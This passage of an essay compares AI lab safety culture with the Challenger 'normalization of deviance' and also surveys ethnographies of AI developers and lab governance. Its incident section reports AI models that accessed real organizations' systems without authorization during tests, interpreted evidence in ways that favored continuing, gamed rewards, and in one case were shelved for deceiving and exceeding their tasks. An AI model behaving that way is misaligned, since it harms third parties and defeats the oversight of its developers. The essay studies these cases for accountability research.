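A researcher would mainly want to know whether OpenAI decided what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve before or after it saw what Astra's safeguards could do. If it set the standard afterward, it repeated what the booster engineers did when they found erosion and then calculated how much was safe.

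It is also unclear who did this work. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The answer matters because NASA had cut its safety staff before the Challenger disaster.

### Revision as learning

The labs can reasonably reply that people should revise safety rules as they learn. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists planned updates among the features that such frameworks share. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for agreeing on safeguards now and "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and says that labs should have to produce structured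 safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, though OpenAI admits that this is still an aspiration.

The reasons people give for changing a rule reveal more about drift than whether the rule became stricter or looser. NASA raised the pressure of its leak check to be more careful, and this caused more erosion. A looser rule can be right if the old one was a guess. A better understanding of how a failure happens is a good reason to revise a limit, but a run of releases without a disaster is a weak one, as NASA's 24 safe launches were. A researcher could also ask whether any revision ever made it harder to release a model that was already scheduled.

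### Models that entered real systems during tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had connected them. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the systems as simulated.

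In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. After a longer assessment, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had been willing to cause harm in order to finish a task. It also reported a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic admitted that it had described milder forms of both behaviors in earlier system cards, and that its tests before release had not revealed anything this severe. This fits Vaughan's account fairly well. A researcher would want to know whether anyone had argued that a mild form was tolerable because the previous model had shown it too.

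The incidents themselves can't have come to seem normal, however, because nobody at Anthropic knew about them, whereas NASA's engineers saw the burned rings after each flight. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model in February and didn't find the incident until August. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts from such tests. Structural secrecy fits better, because the transcripts existed but the division of work between Anthropic and its partner made it less likely that anyone would read them.

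Some smaller decisions look more like the ones Vaughan studied. A training environment is a set of tasks in which a model practices and earns rewards, and a faulty one can teach it to cheat. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring it was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged some as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed some of those flags as false alarms, and training continued with the flawed environments.

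Here people did see a warning, review it and accept the risk, at the routine level where Vaughan found normalization. It is unclear why they dismissed the flags. They may have misjudged a few difficult cases, or they may have seen so many flags that they had come to expect false alarms. The second explanation would be much closer to what happened with the O-rings.

Anthropic also did things that count against drift. In February it threw away three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of those in use, and reinstated them only after repairs. Its released models have generally become less likely to interpret evidence conveniently. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, was willing to take a severely harmful action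 about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. At NASA, by contrast, the accepted damage grew. But 30 percent is still a lot, and Anthropic calls the newer models' rates concerning. The danger is that the next model will be judged against this figure and look good by comparison.

Anthropic's public statements that summer are a poor guide to these events. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. But Anthropic later said it had paused some security tests after the incidents, and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

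### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people had asked of it. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorized task and one of reporting its own actions.

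OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model is the best evidence so far against simple drift. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, so people with doubts spoke up and won, even though OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. He expected people to dismiss the decision as publicity, and replied that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The model's problems were also ambiguous, like those NASA tended to accept. There had been no accident, and a determined manager could have called the results a matter of degree.

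But one refusal doesn't show how many other bad results people accepted. NASA also stopped flying for some problems while it kept flying with the O-ring problem. The predecessor's own behavior also matters when a new model is compared with it. On the same day, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, that model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. If a new model only has to behave as well as the last one, every release moves the limit, like the "elastic waistband" that the Columbia board described. Jain's public remarks don't make clear whether OpenAI's bar works that way.

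Outsiders can't look up the limit either, because the April 2025 framework doesn't give one for deception or for exceeding instructions. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Comparing the next released version's results on those two tests with the results that stopped GPT-6.1 would show whether the limit had changed.

### The records that would decide it

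Much of the material is already public. A researcher can compare dated versions of the frameworks and read the system cards chronologically, noting when a behavior first appears and how the wording changes. Anthropic has published its incident reports and the full transcript of the most serious case. OpenAI also has a second document, written for California and European rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a researcher should note which one a decision followed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. These reviews could eventually produce a regular series like the one Vaughan had for the boosters.

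But these are finished documents, and Vaughan's best evidence was the paperwork that people produced while they were still deciding. At OpenAI, the counterpart would be the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and the leadership's answers, especially any rejections. At Anthropic, it would be the log of dismissed flags with each reviewer's reason. At either company, a researcher would also need to know when people set a limit and when they first saw the result it applied to. Neither company publishes these records. The researcher would also need uneventful cases, such as odd results that led to nothing and releases that slipped by a week without an announcement, because a collection of only known failures would make any lab look like NASA in 1985.

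In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) call for developers to document their decisions about risk and the reasons for them. They draw on research about Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. Signed forms alone would therefore not be enough, just as they were not enough at NASA.

METR's independent investigation of the Anthropic incidents is currently the best chance of seeing such material. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR's investigators could ask the people who approved each model which earlier result they had in mind when they decided a new one was acceptable.

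## What field studies of AI developers have found so far

Anthropologists were watching people build AI long before METR's investigators got access to Anthropic's transcripts. The best known of them, Diana Forsythe, worked in the 1980s and 1990s among people building expert systems. The builders wanted these programs to match a human specialist, such as a doctor choosing an antibiotic, by applying a large set of "if this, then that" rules. "Knowledge engineers", usually graduate students, interviewed the specialist face to face and then wrote the rules.

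### Forsythe and the "real work"

Forsythe's father, George Forsythe, had founded Stanford's computer science department, and she later wrote an essay about doing research in her parents' field. At Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory she worked with Bruce Buchanan, who had helped create some of the first expert systems. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) describes mistakes engineers made when interviewing experts, in how they asked questions and how they thought about knowledge. Forsythe was advising the people she studied, as Vaughan later did at NASA.

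Forsythe's most useful finding is that AI researchers described their work to her as programming or designing systems, and consistently left out meetings and other social activity. According to Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, they omitted these activities because they considered them inferior to "the real work", which could not have been done without them. Forsythe called such omissions "deletions".

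In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe argued that the engineers treated their experts' work in the same selective way. A doctor explaining a diagnosis in an interview, for example, will probably describe the reasoning and forget the nurse who noticed that the patient looked worse. Rules based on the interview contain only part of what the clinic's staff know, and the system fails on real patients. Builders said such a system "fell off the knowledge cliff", meaning it worked well within its subject and badly just outside it. A program might reason expertly about infections and still ask a man if he was pregnant. The builders saw this as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought their assumptions about knowledge were partly to blame.

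The evidence for the deletions is good, because Forsythe could compare what people said with what they did. Whether the deletions caused the failures is less certain. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course, Daniel Roy blames the rule format, which he argues would have forced anybody into a narrow idea of knowledge. He also says that Forsythe ignored AI researchers outside expert systems who had thought harder about the problem. Both points are fair, but the format can't explain why engineers usually interviewed a single expert when they could have watched several at work.

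People in the laboratories did not always understand what Forsythe was doing either. Nardi reports that one physician called her a "walking tape recorder" and another suggested putting her interview transcripts on the web. Someone at an AI lab might now suggest that an ethnographer use a model to extract the findings from the field notes, which would break a promise of confidentiality, just as putting the transcripts on the web would.

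Forsythe drowned in 1997, and colleagues collected her essays in *Studying Those Who Study Us*. The book also describes how laboratories worked like families that kept women in lesser roles. According to AcaWiki's entry on the book, it includes a critical response by James Fleck and Forsythe's reply.

Today's models learn from data, so nobody has to write down their knowledge rule by rule, but Forsythe's comparison would still be easy to repeat. A researcher could ask engineers at an AI lab to describe their work, then follow them for a week to see what they had left out. If the engineers hadn't mentioned reading transcripts of a model's mistakes, that would suggest such reading gets little credit.

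### Studies of the community around the labs

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a study of the AI safety community in 2024. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

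Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities support one another. A student who joins a reading group may find the forums, take the community's career advice, get a job at a tech company and keep reading safety papers posted on the same forums. By then the student's friends, employer and sources of information may all share the belief that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2022 the community received a large amount of money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange went bankrupt that November. The community survived, which suggests that more than his money held it together, though it also had other donors.

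The researchers chose to describe one community in depth and did not compare it with others. Their study doesn't show that the community's beliefs are wrong or that it is unusually closed. Traweek's physicists also traded students, relied on gossip and were sure that the best people rose. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a more specific worry, that safety researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world but may have lost some of academia's strengths. A researcher could test this by following one influential forecast from a forum post to a lab's planning document and noting who had tried to find fault with it. Princeton CITP says that members of the group also began studying the work practices of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. That would bring them closer to the labs' daily work.

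Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Yale who once worked at an AI startup, has done fieldwork among model builders in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Encoding the Future* (Kaplan 2024), a research grant summary, describes his plan to combine participant observation, interviews and media analysis, both at official industry sites and outside work. In a post for an anthropology blog, Kaplan describes taking a bus from San Francisco that August to Burning Man, a weeklong festival in the Nevada desert, where he stayed at a camp. This is similar to Gusterson's approach in Livermore, which included fieldwork with the softball team.

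Spencer Kaplan of NYU says his dissertation examines how the developers of some of the most capable AI systems study and deploy them with techniques from the human sciences and from managing human labor. Although they build these systems, the developers often describe them as beyond comprehension and control. The techniques could include interviewing a model, giving it a psychological test, or reviewing its performance as if it were an employee. These methods are sensible to try on a system whose workings nobody can read directly. But questionnaires designed for people rely on assumptions that may not hold for a model, such as that the same respondent will be there to answer next week.

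The engineers Forsythe knew thought that knowledge was a simple matter and saw little need for social science, whereas the developers Kaplan describes have adopted its methods. This raises a problem that Forsythe identified late in her career, when companies had begun to value ethnography and trainers were offering three-day courses in it, as if it were just talking to people. A fieldworker could ask who at an AI lab designs the interviews with models, and what training they have had. Kaplan's full evidence will come with his dissertation. For now, his contrast between building a system and not understanding it is a well-placed observation, but it is hard to say how many developers it fits.

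Joseph Wilson's *Humans of AI* (2026) covers many more kinds of people. He visits chip design labs, coding bootcamps and organizations that teach AI to speak dozens of languages, and meets "ghost workers", whose unseen labor supports the big tech platforms. Other chapters are about entrepreneurs, rationalists, "doomers" and people who hope that technology will end death. Wilson argues that AI depends on human work at every stage. He treats poorly paid workers as makers of AI alongside the engineers, which helps with a problem in Kunda's study, where the official culture was barely addressed to clerical staff. But the book's 354 pages leave only about 25 for each group. That is enough to introduce people and their beliefs, though probably not to follow one decision through an organization.

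### Inside smaller organizations

Researchers have been able to observe AI development from inside small or academic organizations. Hoffman (2015) studied two university AI labs whose members had to balance trying to understand intelligence with building useful technology. For the Lund University dissertation *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl observed scientists who build computer vision models or adapt existing ones to local needs. The sociologist Florian Jaton calls this kind of research an "AI lab study", where "lab" can mean any place that develops AI.

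For *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, Wu (2024) did fieldwork at a nonprofit that trains diplomats from small and developing states. From October to December 2023, Wu visited its developers in Belgrade twice, joined online meetings, read code and interviewed people. The developers were building a system that transcribes conference sessions, summarizes them and answers questions about what speakers said. Wu concluded that the developers' worldviews and relationships had influenced the system's design in ways that someone testing only the finished system would miss.

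Wu criticizes the ordinary ethics audit, which starts from general principles and usually takes place after a system is built. For example, an auditor hired by the drug company AstraZeneca turned the principle "fair" into two statements about data and the treatment of people, then checked them against interviews and company documents. An auditor who works this way may never learn which other designs the developers considered or why they rejected them. Wu therefore proposes "ethnographic audit trails", records that an observer keeps while developers are making their choices.

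An audit trail of this kind could show whether OpenAI set its standard for Astra's safeguards before or after seeing how they performed. It would be harder to keep at OpenAI than in Belgrade. After Greg Brockman's private notes became court exhibits, employees might well say less in front of someone writing everything down. Three months at a nonprofit show that an observer can collect this material, but not that the records would change a decision or that a company with competitors would let anyone keep them.

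Employees can also study their own workplace through insider action research, in which a member of an organization tries to solve a problem there and studies the attempt. Simon Jarvers was the AI governance officer of a startup that makes training and support software for industry, and a researcher at the Technical University of Munich. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) turned the parts of the European Union's AI Act that matter most to developers into 14 requirements. In a workshop, the company's developers compared these with their current practice, suggested ways to meet them and ranked the suggestions. The researchers surveyed the developers' opinions before and after, and followed what happened to three of the requirements.

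The developers welcomed some requirements because these matched what they already wanted to do, thought their existing work satisfied others, and saw the rest as administrative overhead. They gave priority to rules that helped users or made their own work easier, and saw rules meant to let somebody verify their work as box-ticking. This should worry anyone who hopes to learn about AI labs from safety documents, because outsiders depend on those verification rules. NASA's booster managers had the opposite problem, since they took their paperwork seriously and felt safer for having done it.

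The startup had only about ten people in development and related roles, and its products did not fall into the law's high-risk categories, so nobody had to choose between following a rule and launching a product. Jarvers also had a professional interest in making governance look worthwhile. An outside researcher helped run the workshop, which reduces that problem somewhat. But the chief technology officer approved the study and helped choose the participants, and the researchers say their aim did not conflict with the company's interests. An employee whose findings could embarrass the company would find it much harder to do such a study.

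Three graduate students in computing studied themselves. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) recorded 16 hours of discussion over six months about feeling out of place in university AI research. They recall an assignment that required them to remove unusual patients from medical records before training a model to predict insurance risk, and they recognized people like themselves among those removed. The assignment asked students to think about the people they were dropping, then had them continue with the "cleaned" data anyway. The students call one habit they noticed "affect abstraction", in which researchers distance themselves emotionally from their work to tolerate the harm they see. It resembles the way Livermore's designers talked about a "device". Three critics of a field can't show how common the habit is, but they noticed that their professors were teaching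 it, perhaps without knowing.

### Hao's reporting on OpenAI

The most detailed account of life inside a leading lab is *Empire of AI*, by Karen Hao, a journalist who began reporting on AI in 2018. Hao says the book draws on more than 300 interviews, about half of them with current or former OpenAI staff. By comparison, Gusterson taped more than 100 interviews. Hao also collected many documents and messages, though far fewer than Vaughan had in her NASA archive.

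Hao describes her checks more fully than most ethnographers do. She and her fact-checkers often asked people to repeat a remembered quotation months later to see whether it had changed. She also looked for a second source or a document for each scene. These checks are better at catching a false memory than a mistaken belief that several people share about why something happened. Outside readers can catch other errors. In late 2025 the blogger Andy Masley showed that her book had greatly exaggerated how much water a planned data center in Chile would use, and Hao acknowledged the error, which came from a mix-up of units. Masley could find it because the figures were public, but nobody outside OpenAI can check an account of a meeting there in the same way.

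Long reporting has much in common with ethnography. Hao returned to the same subject for years, talked to people at very different levels, and gathered the kind of detail a fieldworker would want. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* includes her account of a woman called Winnie, who did piecework for a company that supplies AI developers. Winnie waited months for a task, and when tasks came she would work 22 hours straight to feed her children.

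But Hao mostly had to ask people about events after they happened. Reporters also need dramatic events, so a boardroom fight will get far more space than forty dull meetings in which everyone agreed to a release. People with a grievance also have more reason to call a reporter. Ethnographers usually promise to disguise people, while journalists name the company and may publish over its objections, which often makes journalism better for holding a lab to account.

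Hao told Scientific American that it is really hard to know whether Sam Altman believes that AI could save or destroy humanity, or finds the belief politically useful. Kunda had the same difficulty with managers at Tech, even after a year. Hao also calls the pursuit of artificial general intelligence "a faith-based idea". That may describe how some people at OpenAI hold the belief, but people can hold a true belief with religious fervor, so her interviews can't show whether it is wrong.

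### The study that is missing

As of December 5, 2026, no independent ethnographer has publicly reported a long, open-ended stay inside a leading AI lab. A reviewer of *Humans of AI* calls Wilson "an ethnographer in an AI lab", but the sites his publisher lists do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any of their main competitors. Such a study could be under way. Gusterson's book came out about seven years after he finished his fieldwork, so someone who entered a lab in 2023 might still be writing.

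| Study | Access | Main evidence | Closest classic study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Community around the labs | Forums, forecasts, papers, prizes | Traweek, on how a research community renews itself |
| Kaplan | Industry sites and life outside work | Observation, interviews, media | Gusterson |
| Wilson | Many sites, from bootcamps to chip labs | Observation, interviews | Gusterson, over a much wider area |
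| Wu | Inside a nonprofit, with permission | Meetings, code, interviews | Traweek, on a far shorter visit |
| Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos | One researcher employed by the startup | Workshop, surveys, follow-up | Kunda, for access only |
| Hao | Mostly outside OpenAI | Interviews, messages, documents | Gusterson for access, Vaughan for reconstructing past events |

Jarvers is closer to Edgar Schein, the consultant who helped DEC while studying it, than to any of the four classic researchers. Kunda had no program of his own to promote at Tech. Nobody has published a year of observation like Kunda's from a leading AI lab, or a book like Vaughan's that follows a single safety problem through years of a lab's own records.

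Refusals by companies may not be the only reason. Aradau, Blanke and Pelizza, who organized a 2026 conference panel on methods for studying AI, point out that AI is now designed, tested and used in many places at once, which limits what interviews and observation can show. One speaker, who had done fieldwork in an AI laboratory, thought ethnographers should pay more attention to how the technology operates, which is similar to Latour's complaint about Traweek. Speakers from a study of a Danish government taskforce had also had some trouble with access, but they disagreed that new tools were needed. They thought the classic methods were still rich enough and that researchers should use them.

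The Danish team's view seems right for questions about release decisions. Thousands of people and many contractors may work on a model, but the few who decide whether to release it still meet in a room or on a video call. A lab employee could get access to study them by doing a doctorate on the lab, as Jarvers did at the startup, with a supervisor outside the company and a written right to publish. The lab's lawyers would have to agree to these terms before anyone knew what the study would find.

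## Where mission-driven AI labs differ from the four settings

The leading AI labs are mission-driven, meaning that they present a public purpose, such as making advanced AI safe, as their reason to exist. Livermore and NASA also had missions, deterrence and space flight respectively. But AI labs combine a mission with stock market wealth, a very large public and staff who can leave for a rival. A doctoral student inside one would therefore see several things that Kunda, Gusterson, Traweek and Vaughan never saw. These differences make some parts of the older studies less useful as models and other parts more useful.

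### Open talk about catastrophe

Livermore's designers mostly kept their doubts to themselves, whereas people at AI labs talk about catastrophe so often that they have a slang term, "p(doom)", for a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to disaster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board and its safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and thinks most people could then die.

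The best evidence about ordinary staff comes from Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who describes her work as an anthropology of disruption. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, she described talking with researchers from the leading labs for an hour each, off the record. She asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Most had no idea. Sun says it is not uncommon for lab researchers to believe AI has something like a 10 percent chance of killing everybody, so she also asked why they were building it.

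The more common answer was that success would be worth the risk, because AI could end disease and free people from work they dislike. Other researchers thought somebody would build superintelligence anyway. They reasoned that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would continue, so a worried researcher might as well stay, try to make the product safer and own part of the company. Sun also met a few influential people who cared little whether humans stayed in charge, though she considers this a minority view.

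Livermore's theory of deterrence also made danger a reason to do the work, but success there meant the weapons would never be used. An AI researcher with a p(doom) of 10 percent has to accept that the product itself may cause the disaster. *Nuclear Rites* is therefore a limited guide to AI labs, because Gusterson explained how people at an institution avoid discussing a troubling subject together. A fieldworker at an AI lab would have to explain how people can discuss such a subject with colleagues and still continue the work.

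The numbers may mean less than they appear to. Axios suggests that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has given his own estimate, calls all such figures gut feeling. Alternatively, talking frankly about danger may have become part of the job, as joking about the culture was at Tech. A fieldworker could ask lab employees what figure would make them stop working on a model, and whether a colleague had ever asked them that.

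The habit seems to depend more on the community than on the technology. Los Alamos now runs OpenAI's models. The journalist Joshua Keating visited in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Keating that he had no p(doom) and didn't think most of his colleagues did either. "We don't talk about it," he said. A physicist called AI "just more math". Others compared today's AI "doomers" to the Manhattan Project scientists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

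These interviews support only a limited comparison. Fairchild was talking about AI, so his answer doesn't show whether people at Los Alamos discuss the odds of nuclear war. Most of those quoted were senior staff speaking to a visiting reporter. Fairchild was also guessing about his colleagues, and Gusterson's designers often guessed wrong about theirs. Some of Sun's interviewees were friends or acquaintances, and nobody else can check what they said. In *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*, Sun (2026) reports more than 50 interviews for her New York Times essay on the subject, but that total includes economists and policy experts.

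Fieldworkers who rely on Bay Area parties need to know who is speaking. Sun says that "doomer" is a low-status label among startup founders and investors, but less so at the labs, where many people hold the views it describes. A fieldworker who hears the word used as an insult at a party may be learning what founders and investors think, rather than what lab staff think.

### Shares worth millions

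Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron 2026) cites estimates that nearly all of them became millionaires on paper, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and that about 600 early employees held more than $100 million. These estimates come from an outside firm's model and could be far off. Even so, it is safe to say that no weapons designer or NASA engineer had this much money that depended on an employer's success.

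The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the second day's close as $88.91. An employee with $10 million in shares on Thursday evening had about $850,000 less by Friday's close. Most people could probably learn to ignore such swings, but the price would be harder to ignore in a meeting about whether to delay a major release, because everyone there would know that a delay might lower it.

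At Anthropic the mission and the shares reward the same behavior, at least until safety requires the company to give up revenue. This makes it harder to use Kunda's concept of normative control, which depends on telling apart people who work for money and people who identify with the company's goals. But the share sale gives ethnographers an opportunity that Kunda did not have, because once employees are free to sell, some will be able to afford never to work again. If they keep coming in on weekends, pay is a poor explanation, although they may be staying for their friends or the prestige rather than the mission.

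Sun found that some people want shares for a reason specific to AI. They fear that when machines can do most jobs, anyone without a "stake" in a leading lab, meaning equity, will have no economic power and belong to a "permanent underclass". Sun says this is partly an edgy joke and that most people don't literally believe it. But she takes it seriously because young workers have told her privately that the fear led them to seek jobs at AI labs. A friend in a Berkeley doctoral program told Sun that about half the program's cohort was graduating early to join the labs, and that some had shaped their dissertations to improve their chances.

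That is one friend's account of one cohort. If the pattern is wider, it changes who is left to study or criticize the labs, since Sun has also seen independent writers and policy advocates take lab jobs. It also ties people's forecasts to their finances in an unusual way. The more powerful someone expects AI to become, the more they want the shares, and the shares are worth more if others expect the same. The careers of Traweek's physicists depended on their theories, but the physicists could not invest money in those theories being right.

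Staff at Google DeepMind are in a different position because their parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded since 2004 and earns most of its money from other businesses. A breakthrough at the lab would have to be enormous to multiply the value of their shares. Tech Brew suggested in 2026, before Anthropic's offering, that the prospect of such gains might help explain why several top Google researchers had recently left for rivals that were not yet public. Comparing people who left with people who turned down similar offers would show whether money was the main reason.

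### Leaving for a rival

Unlike Roger Boisjoly, who could not take his doubts about the O-rings to another company building shuttle boosters, AI researchers can leave and continue much the same work at another lab nearby. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that this gives them unusual power over their employers. An AI technologist had told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, but a lab that lost its best people could still be in serious trouble.

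According to the essay, staff have used this power to oppose military contracts, ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own company, and publish open letters calling for more whistleblower protection. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse, and he got his job back. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and later Safe Superintelligence, in some cases saying they wanted to build AI with different values.

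This weakens the Challenger comparison in one respect. Thiokol's engineers had to persuade their managers or give in, whereas an AI researcher can also object by leaving. But those who leave can no longer object from inside the lab. If the people most worried about a release resign before its review, the review may go smoothly because nobody is left to argue. *Researchers United?* treats employees as society's first and last line of defense, but admits that no single employee may be able to stop a release. It also notes that employees who resign are replaced, though often by people with similar ideas.

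Turnover could weaken or strengthen the normalization of deviance. A newcomer from another lab might be shocked by a problem that long-serving staff have learned to tolerate. But newcomers don't remember the original limit, and may assume that whatever they find on arrival is normal. A researcher could compare how long-serving staff and recent hires rate the same odd test result.

*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* (2024) questioned whether founding new labs was a good way to make AI safer, since each new company takes longer to catch up and then needs the same huge investments, which push it toward ordinary business. The essay suggested that safety-minded researchers might do more good by staying at an established company, even Google, and accepting that they would matter less there. Leaving need not be final, since Christiano came back to OpenAI as a director.

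All this movement between employers makes Traweek a better model for fieldwork than Kunda. Kunda could treat Tech as a fairly self-contained world, but Traweek studied a field in which people, gossip and reputations traveled between laboratories. A study of AI could likewise follow ten researchers through several employers. Those who have just moved are especially useful because they still notice what is different about their new workplace.

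### Who can overrule the investors

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Each also gives people other than its investors a say in choosing its board. Kunda's account of Tech describes nothing similar. NASA answered to Congress and the White House, which had no share price to consider but wanted the agency to keep to a schedule.

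| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation, on the stock market since November 2026 | Public benefit corporation since October 2025 | Division of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company |
| Who can outvote ordinary investors | A trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders control the vote for the other three | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors | Alphabet's founders, through shares with extra votes |
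| What has happened under pressure | No public conflict between the trust and the company | The earlier nonprofit board removed Altman, but he returned within days | Google made promises about an ethics board when it bought DeepMind; Sun counts them among safety talk meant to win over researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Zinner describes a single special share, held by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. The general shareholder vote elects three directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop some company decisions. Anthropic calls the trust an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. It has places for five trustees, who choose new trustees themselves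 and can renew their one-year terms indefinitely. In 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

It is unclear how much protection this gives. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asks more specifically whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target.

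Legal scholars have offered two reasons to expect failure. One is "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but harmful activity, and a bidder who would take it up offers shareholders a high price. Each small shareholder may dislike the harm but knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so most of them sell. Managers can foresee such a bid, so they take up the activity first to keep their jobs. Anthropic's founders seem to have prevented this, since no bidder can outvote their 50.1 percent.

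*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies have limited the power of shareholders but not that of "superstakeholders", the scarce staff and few technology giants they depend on, who also profit if the company grows. Its main example is Altman's return to OpenAI, which it attributes to Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce. *Researchers United?* cites the same event as proof of employees' power to do good. The two readings agree on who won but differ over what the employees wanted. Messages from that week would be better evidence of this than interviews now, because people have had three years to reinterpret their motives.

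The other reason comes from *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), which says that companies have only once before let self-appointed "mission guardians" override investors, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. In the paper's account, the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they intended. The second failure is more serious, because such guardians are meant to give up some profit. But one company is weak evidence for a prediction. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried thinks OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did not fix the underlying problem.

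Neither argument covers in much detail what the guardians would know, and Vaughan's work is more useful on that question. Anthropic's trustees are further from the daily work than NASA's top managers were, and they rely even more on other people's summaries. A trust with every legal power it needs could still fail through structural secrecy. A researcher could trace one troubling test result to find out whether it reached the trustees, and in what form.

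Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of its stock and Google 13.4 percent, in shares without a general vote. Google also has its own AI lab, which competes with Anthropic. Supplier contracts set when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

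### Products that a billion people already use

SLAC had no customers, Livermore designed nuclear weapons that were not supposed to be used, and the shuttle carried a handful of people at a time. OpenAI, by contrast, reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If a flaw in a model harmed one in a million of them each week, it would harm 1,200 people a week, and a test with 10,000 conversations would probably miss it.

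The public uses these models while researchers inside and outside the labs are still working out how the models behave. Releasing a model at this stage can be reasonable, because some problems appear only in ordinary use, and a company can change or withdraw a model after release, while NASA could not change a shuttle after liftoff. But being able to fix a model later can also make the review before release feel less final. A person who is unsure about a test result may agree to the release because the team can watch what happens.

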